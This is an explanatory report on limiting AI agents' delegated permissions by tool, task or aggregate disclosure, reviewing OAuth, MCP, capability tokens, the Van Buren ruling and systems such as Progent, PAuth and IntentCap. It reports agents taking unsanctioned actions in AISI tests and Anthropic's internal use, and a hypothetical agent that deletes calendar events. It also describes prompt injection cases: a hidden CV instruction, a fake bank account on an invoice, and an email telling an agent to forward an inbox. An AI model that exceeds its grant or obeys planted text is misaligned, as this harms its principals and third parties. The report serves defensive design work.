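# Scoping Delegated Permissions for AI Agents: by Tool, by Activity or by What They Infer

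## How AI agents receive permission, and three ways to limit it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and making calls to software, without a person directing each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "send email" or "transfer money", and an operation is a specific use of a tool, such as "transfer £100 to Bob". Before the agent starts, someone has to decide which operations it may carry out. This permission, recorded with its conditions, is called a grant. A grant can be limited by the tools the agent may reach, by the particular task, or by the information that the agent's operations reveal when taken together.

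### An agent at work

For example, an office assistant agent might have mail, bank, file and web-search tools. An employee tells it to check that a supplier, Harrow Print, is still trading, pay its three March invoices, and email a summary to the finance manager by Friday. The invoices are for £1,900, £1,650 and £1,200, which add up to £4,750, and the employee limits the total payment to £4,800.

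This instruction gives a goal but not the steps. The agent's software sends a language model the instruction, a description of the tools and any results so far. The model proposes a step, perhaps a web search for the supplier's name. The software runs the search, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (Windley, 2026) treats this cycle of planning, acting, observing and replanning as the defining characteristic of agents.

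The choice of route matters for permission because different routes access different data. If the web search finds nothing, the assistant might look through the mailbox for a recent letter from Harrow Print, and it would then read mail that the web search would not have accessed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an assistant that prepares a report from company records. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which would disclose them to an outside party. Both routes produce the report, so completing the task does not prove that the agent stayed within its grant.

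### From log-in to call

The employee has accounts with the mail provider and the bank, but the assistant does not. A crude workaround is for the employee to give the assistant a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the technical standard behind many consent screens on the web, lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The outside application has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. The owner can shut it out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents access with a stated scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a customer lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without giving the service her log-in.

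For the office assistant's access to mail, the usual sequence runs like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the employee's browser to the mail provider's own log-in page. The employee logs in there, so the assistant never receives the password.
2. A consent screen lists the access the assistant has requested, and the employee approves it.
3. The provider returns a short code, which the assistant's software exchanges for an access token.
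4. Whenever the assistant reads or sends mail, its software attaches the token to the call, and the mail server checks the token before responding.

The employee logs in and approves the access, but is not involved after that. The server then checks whether the token is valid and covers the request. This check ordinarily does not include the three invoices, the ceiling or the Friday deadline. Access may also outlast the task, because OAuth lets a provider issue a refresh token, which the software can use to get new access tokens as the old ones expire.

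Windley calls this lasting kind of permission standing authority. It suits people in known roles, whom an organisation trusts to use judgment. He contrasts it with delegated authority, which a principal gives for a specific purpose, under defined conditions and for a limited time. He argues that an agent with an ordinary role and token has more authority than its principal meant to give it. OAuth can partly address this, because a provider can issue an access token that grants less access than was approved. Attenuation means passing on a permission in a narrower form, never a wider one. If the office assistant delegated the check on Harrow Print to a second agent, it could give that agent access to the web-search tool but not to the bank.

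### Ability and authority

An agent's ability is what it can do, whether or not it has permission. The bank tool may be able to pay any account in the country, while the employee has authorised only three payments to one supplier. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, Bucci and Lu point out that a system can perform a task accurately and still act outside its authority. They also warn that without controls to keep ability and authority separate, systems act to the limit of what they can do. Zhou and Zhang apply the same distinction to tools, noting that an agent that can call a tool does not necessarily have permission to call it.

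Two disclosures from 2026 show that capable agents sometimes do things nobody authorised. In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. It said that the test conditions were deliberately permissive and that investigators had found no resulting real-world harm. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by the company's Claude models on real websites, some run by US government agencies, with what the company called minimal real-world impact. The cases come from testing and from a developer's internal use, so neither disclosure gives a rate for ordinary office work.

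### How permission goes wrong

An old precaution is to keep the gap between ability and authority small from the start. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a note on the security of an early shared computer system, Saltzer (1973) credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the idea that every program should have the least privilege necessary to get its job done. A program that prints payslips, for example, needs to read the payroll file but not change it. The programmer can work that out in advance because the program does the same thing every month. An agent, however, picks its plan as it goes, and Zhou and Zhang observe that plans differ in the access they require. To find out whether Harrow Print is still trading, an agent needs only web search on one plan and only the company mailbox on another.

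A program can also misuse a permission that it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare that had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive some of the compiler's optional output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

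Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no means of indicating which one it was using. He called such a program a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, or capability token: an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it in stated ways. Under this scheme the user hands over a token for the output file instead of typing its name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no token to hand over. (Bucci and Lu use "capability" in its everyday sense, for ability, which is a different thing.)

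A deputy is easier to confuse when it runs on a language model. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This can happen because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

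David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers can repair a program like Hardy's compiler, but he doubts that language models can ever be completely repaired, and he advises designers to limit what the system can do through fixed rules outside the model. The office assistant runs this risk every time it opens an invoice. On the second page, a thief could write that Harrow Print has changed banks and give a new account number, and the £1,900 would go to the thief. The assistant has permission to read the invoice and to make payments. A capability token for the bank tool would not prevent the theft if it allowed payment to any account.

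### Three limits on one task

A tool-scoped permission lists the tools or resources an agent may use, whatever the task. For the office assistant, it would name the mail, bank, file and web-search tools. It could also set narrower limits, such as one folder of files, one company account to pay from, and outgoing mail to colleagues only. The agent could then read an invoice in that folder but not open the payroll database. The list would stay the same if next week's task were to renew the office insurance. The software that checks the agent's calls only has to identify the tool and resource each call involves, so it needs no description of the Harrow Print task.

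An activity-scoped permission covers only the operations that one described task requires. Here it would let the agent check whether Harrow Print is still trading, read its three March invoices, pay it £1,900, £1,650 and £1,200, and send a summary to the finance manager. The permission would end once the summary was sent. It would not cover paying an April invoice, even though that payment would use the same bank tool and even if the company really owed the money. Applying this limit takes more information: the task description, the amount and recipient of each payment, and a running total to compare with the £4,800 ceiling. Search warrants pose a similar drafting problem in American law. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically the place to be searched and the things to be seized, a rule known as particularity.

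An aggregate limit restricts what may be learned or disclosed through a set of operations taken together. While looking for the invoices, the assistant might read mail from several suppliers and a page of bank transactions, which together could reveal that the company is running short of cash, even though no single message does. Its web searches also disclose information to the search company. An aggregate limit for this task might allow the finance manager to learn the status of the supplier and the three invoices, and allow the search company to learn only that somebody asked whether Harrow Print is trading. Applying the limit requires a record of what the agent has already read and sent. The £4,800 ceiling also restricts a total, but it is a total of money, so it belongs with the activity limit.

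Lawyers call the reasoning behind aggregate limits the mosaic theory, the idea that individually harmless pieces of information can be sensitive together and should be judged as a whole. A related software technique, information-flow control, labels data by source and sensitivity and checks the labels wherever the data is used or sent.

Each of the three limits checks something different, so each can block an operation that the other two would allow. Suppose the assistant proposes the following operations under the grants just described.

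| Proposed operation | Tool-scoped permission | Activity-scoped permission | Aggregate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Harrow Print £1,650 for its March invoice | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Look up Harrow Print through a company-register service that is not on the list | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| Pay another supplier £400 from the same account | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| After a search on whether Harrow Print is trading, search for the bank details on its invoice to confirm the payee | Allows | Allows | Refuses |

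Both searches in the last row serve the task, and each reveals little on its own. But a search company that sees both could infer that somebody is about to pay a supplier whose financial health is in doubt.

A principal can impose all three limits at once and allow an operation only if it passes every one. Zhou and Zhang describe agent security in similar layers, with one set of policies for what an agent may do and another for how the data it has read may be used and released. An operation can pass one check and fail another, as when an agent may read the March invoices but not send them to anyone.

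The combination will sometimes block a step that the task needs, as with the company register in the table. The assistant can then look for another way or ask for an approval, by which Zhou and Zhang mean explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Windley's design returns each refusal to the agent to use in its next plan, so an assistant denied access to the register might search the web for the same company filing. That search is a new operation and must pass the same checks before it runs.

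## The case for limiting agents by tool and resource

People who favour tool-scoped permission want a limit that software can check without interpreting the task. The office assistant's list might have six lines: read the accounts mailbox, email colleagues, read the invoices folder, search the web, view one company account, and pay from it. A manager can read that list in a minute. If the assistant tries to open the payroll database, its software finds no matching line and blocks the request, regardless of any justification in the model's output.

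The service that owns the resource can make the same check. A bank can't easily learn why a customer's agent is trying to pay Harrow Print, but it can tell which account a request concerns and whether the token covers it. It can refuse a request the token doesn't cover, even if a thief has taken over the agent's software. A year later, an auditor can compare the log with the list without working out what the employee meant by "pay its March invoices".

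A list also blocks mistakes that nobody foresaw. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is asked to find room for a meeting in a user's calendar and does so by deleting existing events. An agent with permission only to read the calendar could not do this, even if the user had never considered the possibility.

### Scopes and tokens

In practice the list is usually an OAuth scope. Hardt defines a scope as a list of text strings, each adding a range of access, and lets the provider decide what the strings mean. A mail provider might define "mail.read" and "mail.send". If the assistant requests both and the employee approves only the first, the provider issues a token for "mail.read" and must tell the assistant's software that it granted less than requested. The mail server will then refuse any attempt to send a message.

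The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules apply this scheme to agents. The protocol, MCP for short, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When an agent first uses a protected file server, the steps are as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a request without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the scope it requires, such as "files:read", and where to find the authorisation server that issues tokens.
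2. The software obtains a token for that scope through the log-in and consent steps described earlier, and names the file server where it will use the token.
3. The file server checks that the token is valid and meant for it, and rejects tokens meant for other servers.
4. If the agent later tries to change a file, the server refuses again and replies that the operation needs "files:write". The software asks for a new token covering both scopes and retries.

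Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a token for the file server does not work on the mail server, and an agent can start with few permissions. However, the software should include its earlier scopes in each new request, so an agent's access tends to grow over a long job. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, links this rule to long-running tasks that need more privileges as new information arrives. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and tools that run as local programs get their credentials in other ways.

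### Putting the payment in the permission

Scopes such as "files:write" and "payments.create" do not identify a particular file or payment. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell address this gap in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396). They consider scopes adequate for reading someone's profile, but not for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. Under their extension, the software sends a structured description of what it wants to do. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with the merchant's account number and a payment reference. The user consents to these details, and the authorisation server and the payment service enforce them together.

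For Harrow Print, the assistant would request three such entries, for £1,900, £1,650 and £1,200, each with the printer's account number. If a thief had hidden a different account number in an invoice, a payment to that account would not match the grant. This protection works only if the approved number comes from the company's own supplier records and not from the invoice.

The way a request groups its details also affects which permissions it covers. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that one entry listing "read" and "write" for "contacts" and "photos" is a request for all four combinations. Software that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate entries.

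This precision makes permissions harder to compare, because each service defines its own fields. One service may treat "write" as including "read" while another does not, and RFC 9396 has no general method for deciding which of two requests is broader. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft extension, adds that the standard does not define a way to describe each service's types of detail, so software depends on separate agreements to learn them. The core MCP rules do not include RFC 9396 among the standards they build on, so an agent can follow those rules in full while holding no permission more precise than "files:write".

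### A token for one file

Capability tokens are an older way to make permission precise. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in a 1966 paper on computers that run several programs at once. The operating system kept a list for each running computation. Each entry, called a capability, pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it. A program referred to an entry by its position and could not forge a new one. Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, described earlier, uses the same idea.

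A token for one file is much narrower than permission to use a file tool. Suppose an assistant needs the three March invoices from an invoices folder that holds 400 documents. Permission to read the folder would cover all 400, while three tokens would cover only the files it needs. If one invoice contained a hidden instruction to open a supplier's contract in the same folder, the assistant would have no token for the contract. The assistant's software could keep the tokens and let the model refer to them only by labels such as "invoice 1", so that text in a document couldn't create another token. But someone has to select the three files first. If the assistant does this itself, it needs permission to search the folder, and the search may reveal a good deal.

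### AC4A: permission for a month or a flight

An agent can often reach the same calendar through a programming interface or a web page, and a rule about one route does not restrict the other. AC4A, a University of Washington prototype by Sharma and Grossman, therefore attaches permissions to the resource. Each permission names a resource and an action, for example "June 2026, read". Resources form a tree, so permission to read 2026 includes permission to read June.

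AC4A allows a call only if nothing is left after subtracting the permissions the agent has from those the call needs. A calendar's developer, for example, supplies one function that works out what a call needs and another that does the subtraction. If an agent asks for events from 1 January to 15 February, the first function might translate this into exactly those 46 days or round it up to the two months. If it rounds up and the agent has permission only for January, February is left over and AC4A refuses the call. Before the agent sees a web page, AC4A covers the protected parts that the agent may not use.

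Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent started with no permissions. After they granted it read access to June 2026, it could see that month, but AC4A still blocked it from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights once it had read access to them. It could book flight DL 1847 only after the user gave permission to create that booking, and it still could not read the credit card. AC4A enforced the same boundaries for an agent working through a browser.

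The demonstration shows that one set of permissions can govern both routes, at least for requests chosen to trigger refusals. Sharma and Grossman did not measure how well the system would resist an attacker or how often it would interfere with ordinary work.

The AC4A paper describes the work of writing and maintaining the mappings as the system's most significant practical limitation. Redesigning a web page can break its mapping, and any element without a mapping stays visible to the agent. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent given write access to a date to move one meeting could later delete another meeting on that date. AC4A also has no simple way to express "checkout under $200", which the developer would have to define as a separate resource from "checkout".

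### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can express that kind of condition because its rules cover both a tool's name and its arguments, the details filled in for a particular call. For the second March invoice, a rule could allow "transfer money" only if the recipient is Harrow Print's account and the amount is £1,650 or less. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It checks calls with ordinary software rather than a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer.

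People can write the rules by hand, but in Progent's automatic mode a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but Progent blocks the call because the rules at that point contain no entry for sending email.

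The hidden instruction might also cause the rule-writing model to add such an entry. To guard against this, Progent compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no call that the current rules forbid. Rules that would allow any additional call need approval, either from a person or through a setting that the user chose beforehand.

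Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other scenarios. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent:

| Test | How the rules were set | Without Progent | With Progent |
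|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Model drafts and updates them, every change approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Model drafts them once, no updates | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first draft and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB | Model drafts and updates them, every change approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB | People write them by hand | 70.3% | 0% |

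In the main tests on both collections, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule updates widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval, which suggests that a human reviewer would not be interrupted constantly.

One of the comparisons was with a rival defence that used a plain list of tools. A model chose the tools a task needed and removed the rest, without looking at the arguments passed to them. This defence stopped fewer attacks and completed fewer tasks than Progent, which Shi and colleagues attribute to having to allow or remove each tool as a whole. If a task needs one payment, for example, such a list has to allow payments to any recipient. The evidence for limiting agents by tool therefore mostly supports detailed rules about how they use each tool.

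The experiment also partly supports the rival position, because a model drafted most of the tested rules from the user's task, which makes them activity-scoped to some degree. It supports the tool-based view by showing that fixed software can enforce detailed rules once someone has written them.

The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. The AgentDojo result assumes a reviewer who would never allow transfers to arbitrary recipients and would spot a malicious address. On ASB, most of the attacks that got past the model's rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the people writing rules by hand had extra knowledge. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because such an attack can succeed without any forbidden call. All the models they tested date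 from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against current agents.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, which they often fail to do. It adds that planted text might lead the update step to loosen the rules. Shi and colleagues tested attacks on that step, with every update approved automatically, and found only a marginal rise in successful attacks.

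### Van Buren and the closed gate

American courts have had to decide whether permission to use a computer depends on purpose. In an FBI sting, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database for about $5,000. He used his own valid credentials, but his department allowed such searches only for law enforcement purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to "exceed authorized access". The Act defines this as using permitted access to a computer to obtain information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain".

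In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision upholding Van Buren's conviction. The vote was 6–3, with Justice Thomas writing the dissent, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. The majority held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his motive did not matter.

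Much of the opinion concerns the word "so", which the majority read as referring back to the use of a computer that the person may access. On that reading, an employee who may open Folder Y does not commit this crime by opening it for a bad reason, but one who gets into a forbidden Folder X does. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test and preferred it partly because it also fits the Act's other offence, access "without authorization". Congress had removed a mention of the user's purpose from an earlier version of the law, and the majority took this as a sign that purpose should no longer count.

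The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that, under the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal if a policy limited the computer to business use. Guilt could also depend on how an employer worded its policy. If one police department banned using the database for private purposes and another banned using information from the database for private purposes, the two rules would forbid much the same conduct, but only a breach of the first would be a crime.

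Supporters of tool-scoped permission can use this last argument. What a purpose-based limit allows can depend on its wording, while nobody without access to a folder can open it, whatever their reasons.

The parallel has limits. The majority was interpreting one definition in a statute that carries up to ten years in prison. It did not say that the police department was wrong to limit searches by purpose, and it agreed that Van Buren had broken the department's policy. The majority worried about turning ordinary employees into criminals, which has little force when the only consequence is that a bank refuses an agent's payment. But it treated that worry as extra support for a reading it had already reached from the Act's text and structure. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, welcomes the decision but points to a footnote that leaves open whether only technical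 barriers count as limits on access under the Act, or whether contracts and policies count too.

The facts also show the weakness of a limit based only on access. Van Buren had permission to use the database, and he used it to run a search for money.

### How much, and to whom?

The main objection to tool-scoped permission is that permission to transfer money does not specify how much or to whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that systems should decide whether to permit each action when the agent calls the tool. An agent with a valid credential may still propose a payment that the user never delegated.

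Supporters can reply that finer rules and low spending caps reduce the damage. The company could give its bank a list of 20 suppliers whose account numbers the finance team has checked, with limits of £2,000 per payment and £6,000 per supplier each month. The bank would then refuse to send £1,900 to the thief's account, without needing to know about the task. If the assistant paid Harrow Print's £1,200 invoice twice, the month's total would reach £5,950 and the bank would allow it. But the money would have gone to a known supplier, which could return it.

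This is a good reply for payments, and probably the strongest practical argument for limiting agents by tool and resource. The bank has to keep a running total, because a rule that checks each call separately would allow ten payments of £2,000. The ceiling also has to be high enough for the busiest legitimate month. With 20 suppliers, the standing limits would allow up to £120,000 a month, compared with the £4,800 the employee set for this task. The company could lower the ceiling to £4,800, for Harrow Print only and until Friday, but it would then be limiting the agent by activity.

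Ceilings help less when the harm is not monetary. A rule can allow the assistant to email only colleagues and send no more than five messages a day. But if the assistant has permission to read the payroll file, it could still send the whole file to the wrong colleague in a single message.

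## The case for limiting agents by activity

The argument for activity-scoped permission is that people delegate tasks rather than tools. The employee's instruction to pay Harrow Print already names the supplier, the three invoices, the total and the deadline, and a list of tools omits most of that information. The assistant does not need the payroll file to make the payment, so a permission based on that task would exclude the file, and the assistant could not email it to the wrong colleague.

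*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares limiting an agent by activity to buying a house through an escrow company. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then deals with the inspector, the lender and the seller. None of them asks the buyer to approve each step, because the contract already covers it. Once the sale closes, the company has no authority to take more money from the buyer's account.

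A permission that outlasts its purpose is a risk in itself. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for permission that becomes stale or excessive as work moves on. A token may stay valid after the task is finished, or expire halfway through. Circumstances can also change while the token is still valid. If the assistant checks Harrow Print and finds that it has stopped trading, the employee would want the payments to stop, but a token valid until Friday would still allow them. An activity-scoped permission can make the payments conditional on the check.

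*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea to the agent itself. An organisation would create an agent for one task, give it only the credentials the task requires, and remove it when the task finishes or runs out of time. Between tasks, no agent would hold credentials that a thief could steal.

### Task-based access control

Security researchers call this approach task-based access control, a term that goes back to a 1997 paper by Thomas and Sandhu. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, define it formally. In slightly simplified notation, the permission Π for a task *t* is a set of pairs:

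Π = {(*s*, *x*) : *s* ∈ tools(*t*), *x* ∈ transactions(*t*, *s*)}

The first function lists the tools the task needs. The second lists what the task needs to do with each tool, such as read or write. The permission starts and ends with the task.

For Harrow Print, the set would include (web search, run), (invoices folder, read), (bank, transfer) and (mail, send), but not (payroll file, read). Renewing the office insurance next week would produce a different set. But the pair (bank, transfer) still allows a payment of any amount to any account, including the thief's.

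To stop the thief, the permission has to cover operations, with their details filled in. Each pair then needs a third element, a condition on those details:

(bank, transfer, recipient = Harrow Print's account and amount = £1,650)

The task now has three payment entries, one for each invoice, and each should work only once. The software checks whether a payment is one of these three, rather than just whether the task involves the bank tool.

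The documentation for OpenFGA, a system for managing permissions, shows how developers can implement task-based permissions. An agent starts with no permissions. When a task begins, the application records what the task may use, such as one Slack channel, and can add an expiry time or a maximum number of calls. For each call, it checks that the task has permission and that the calling agent is assigned to the task. A second agent can share the task or receive a new one with narrower permissions. When the task ends, the application deletes the records.

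The same software also lets a user choose "always allow this", which extends a permission to all of an agent's tasks. A few such choices would restore the standing authority the method is meant to avoid.

Someone still has to work out which permissions a task needs, and OpenFGA's documentation describes this as an active area of research. Traditional systems look up the task in a fixed table, which fails when an agent proposes a task that nobody has listed. Fleming and colleagues propose having a language model write the policy for a new task, score its risk and estimate how uncertain the model is. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes isolating a compromised database. The task includes a firewall change with a risk score of 9.5 out of 10, above the threshold of 8, so the system refers it to a security analyst.

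Fleming and colleagues illustrate this design with scenarios but report no experiment. The agent also submits the description of its own task, and they acknowledge that a malicious agent could word it to obtain too much permission.

### PAuth: checking a payment against the task

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, avoids this problem by starting from the user's own words and treating the agent as untrusted. (One of its designers, Reshabh Sharma, also co-wrote the AC4A paper.)

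Sharma and colleagues distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An ordinary OAuth scope specifies only the operator. PAuth instead treats the task as the user's consent to the operations it requires, and each server determines which calls those are.

Suppose a user has a $400 balance on a Citi credit card and tells an agent to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. PAuth handles the payment as follows:

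1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. Because of the signature, the agent cannot change the wording unnoticed.
2. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program that gets the Citi balance, divides it by four and transfers the result to Citi. Chase never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine the transfer. The result, which Sharma and colleagues call a natural-language slice, is in effect transfer(user, Citi, balance ÷ 4).
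4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed envelope, a record that ties the figure to the request that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4, gets 100 and makes the payment.

If the agent tries to pay $101, or to send $100 to someone else, the call does not match the slice and Chase asks the user whether to allow it. The agent cannot justify a $200 payment by claiming the balance was $800, because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

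A slice can also contain conditions. In one test task, the user asks for the cheapest item in a shop, provided it costs less than $80, but doesn't state the exact amount to pay. Before the bank releases the money, signed records from the shop must show that the item was within budget, that the agent added it to the cart, and that the cart's total equals the payment. In another task, the user asks the agent to refund $10 to a friend but doesn't give the friend's account number, so the slice fixes the recipient as whoever sent the matching $10 payment.

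These checks require every server involved to run a language model on each task, at an average cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task depending on the model. Every server also receives the text of the task, so the bank handling Harrow Print's payment would learn that the employee wanted to check whether the supplier was still trading. Sharma and colleagues consider this disclosure unavoidable, because a server cannot check a call against a task it has not received.

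### AuthBench

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which has 100 ordinary tasks and builds on AgentDojo by adding shopping tasks. After replaying a correct run of each task, they made further calls that changed a payment's amount or recipient, used a tool the task did not involve, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. When it blocked a call, the server asked the user for approval, so the outcome would still depend on the user's answer.

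Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 at least five. With PAuth, users approve each task once. If they had to approve each call separately, they would have to check intermediate figures they had never mentioned.

The perfect score applies to tasks that the researchers reworded where necessary. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100 without asking the user. One of the original tasks was to "check and update my rent payment for the next month". The reworded version identifies the scheduled payment and gives the new amount, 1,200.

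PAuth's guarantee depends above all on an unambiguous task that the user has carefully reviewed. It also requires a genuine review screen, secure connections, servers that report their own data truthfully, and language models that translate the task correctly. In the tests, GPT-4.1 did most of the translation, and three other models made no errors on the tasks they were given. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks. Fixed software handles the later steps, so AuthBench mainly tests whether models can translate clear instructions.

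Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error would usually cause an unnecessary question, since a faulty rule would match an attacker's payment only by coincidence. This is convincing when the attacker's account number appears nowhere in the task, but less so for accidental misreadings, because the agent and the bank may use similar models and make the same mistake. If the employee meant invoices due in March and both models looked for invoices dated in March, the wrong payment could go through.

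Sharma and colleagues intend PAuth to leave no permission in place after a task ends. However, the rules they describe specify a call's tool, details and conditions, but not how many times the call can be made. Their list of adversarial calls also does not include exact repeats of a correct payment, so the test does not show that PAuth would stop an agent from paying the same invoice twice.

### IntentCap: which source may supply which detail

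An agent reads its user's request, its working instructions, documents and tool results together, and any of them can influence any part of a tool call. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, give the example of a user who wants tables extracted from two PDFs and one issue (a work item) created in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF might name a different repository and lead the agent to create the issue there. The agent could also make this error without an attacker, by mistaking a table heading for the repository's name.

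Their system, IntentCap, separates four sources of context and limits what each can supply. For Harrow Print, the division might look like this:

| Source | What it may supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, selected items, destinations and approvals | Pay Harrow Print's three March invoices, up to £4,800 |
| Workflow instructions | Procedure to follow | Check that the supplier is trading before paying |
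| Tool definitions | How to call each tool, and with which credentials | The bank tool needs a recipient and an amount |
| Files and tool results | Observed values | The text of an invoice |

Exactly one of these sources owns each field, or detail, of a call. In the PDF example, the user's request owns the repository's name, so the documents can supply text for the issue but cannot determine where it goes. For the same reason, an account number on an invoice could not replace the supplier's approved account.

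A language model proposes a lease, a short-lived grant for a particular operation. The lease specifies the operation's details, the number of uses and an expiry. Fixed software then checks that each value came from its owner and that the lease gives the agent no more authority than the user did. Each handover to another agent narrows that authority further. For the GitHub task, the lease allows one issue in the repository the user named and expires after its first use. If the model proposes another repository, the software finds no matching words in the user's request and refuses.

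Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from AgentDojo and three other collections of agent tests, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When the researchers merged the four sources into one trusted source, IntentCap accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. When they merged just two of the sources, it accepted between 43% and 50%.

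This comparison is good evidence that the checker needs to know where each value came from. But the 94% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, because several of the test collections consist of attacks that plant text in the wrong source, and a checker that ignored sources was bound to miss many of them.

The evaluation is also preliminary. Zheng and colleagues did not test end-to-end attacks, in which an attacker tries to manipulate a working agent from start to finish, or adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker might try to get a document labelled as the user's own words. As one precaution against this, the prototype does not let documents that a user has pasted into a request supply fields such as destinations and approvals.

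### Who writes the task's policy?

Three other systems let a language model interpret the task and then use ordinary software to check the tool calls. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a prototype from Google. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) adds a second model that can approve steps the first one left out. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and the organisation's data.

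| System | Who writes the task's policy | What checks each call |
|---|---|---|
| PAuth | A model on each server, from the task the user signed | Software on the server that owns the tool |
| IntentCap | A model proposes leases within the limits of the user's selections | Separate software that verifies each field's source |
| Conseca | A model that sees the request and trusted information, but not the contents of emails or files | Software that compares each call with the policy |
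| ToolFence | An isolated model that sees only the request and trusted tool definitions; another can add permissions later | Software that tracks details, stages and number of uses |
| Zhu and Wang's gateway | Rules or a model, always within the organisation's existing policy | Software that compares each call with the request's limits |

Writing the right policy is harder than enforcing it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates the two. Researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for every task, and the agent's model could not add to them. The system passed all eight checks in one set, which covered misuse such as presenting a stolen token without its matching key. Those checks did not test whether software can work out the permission from a request.

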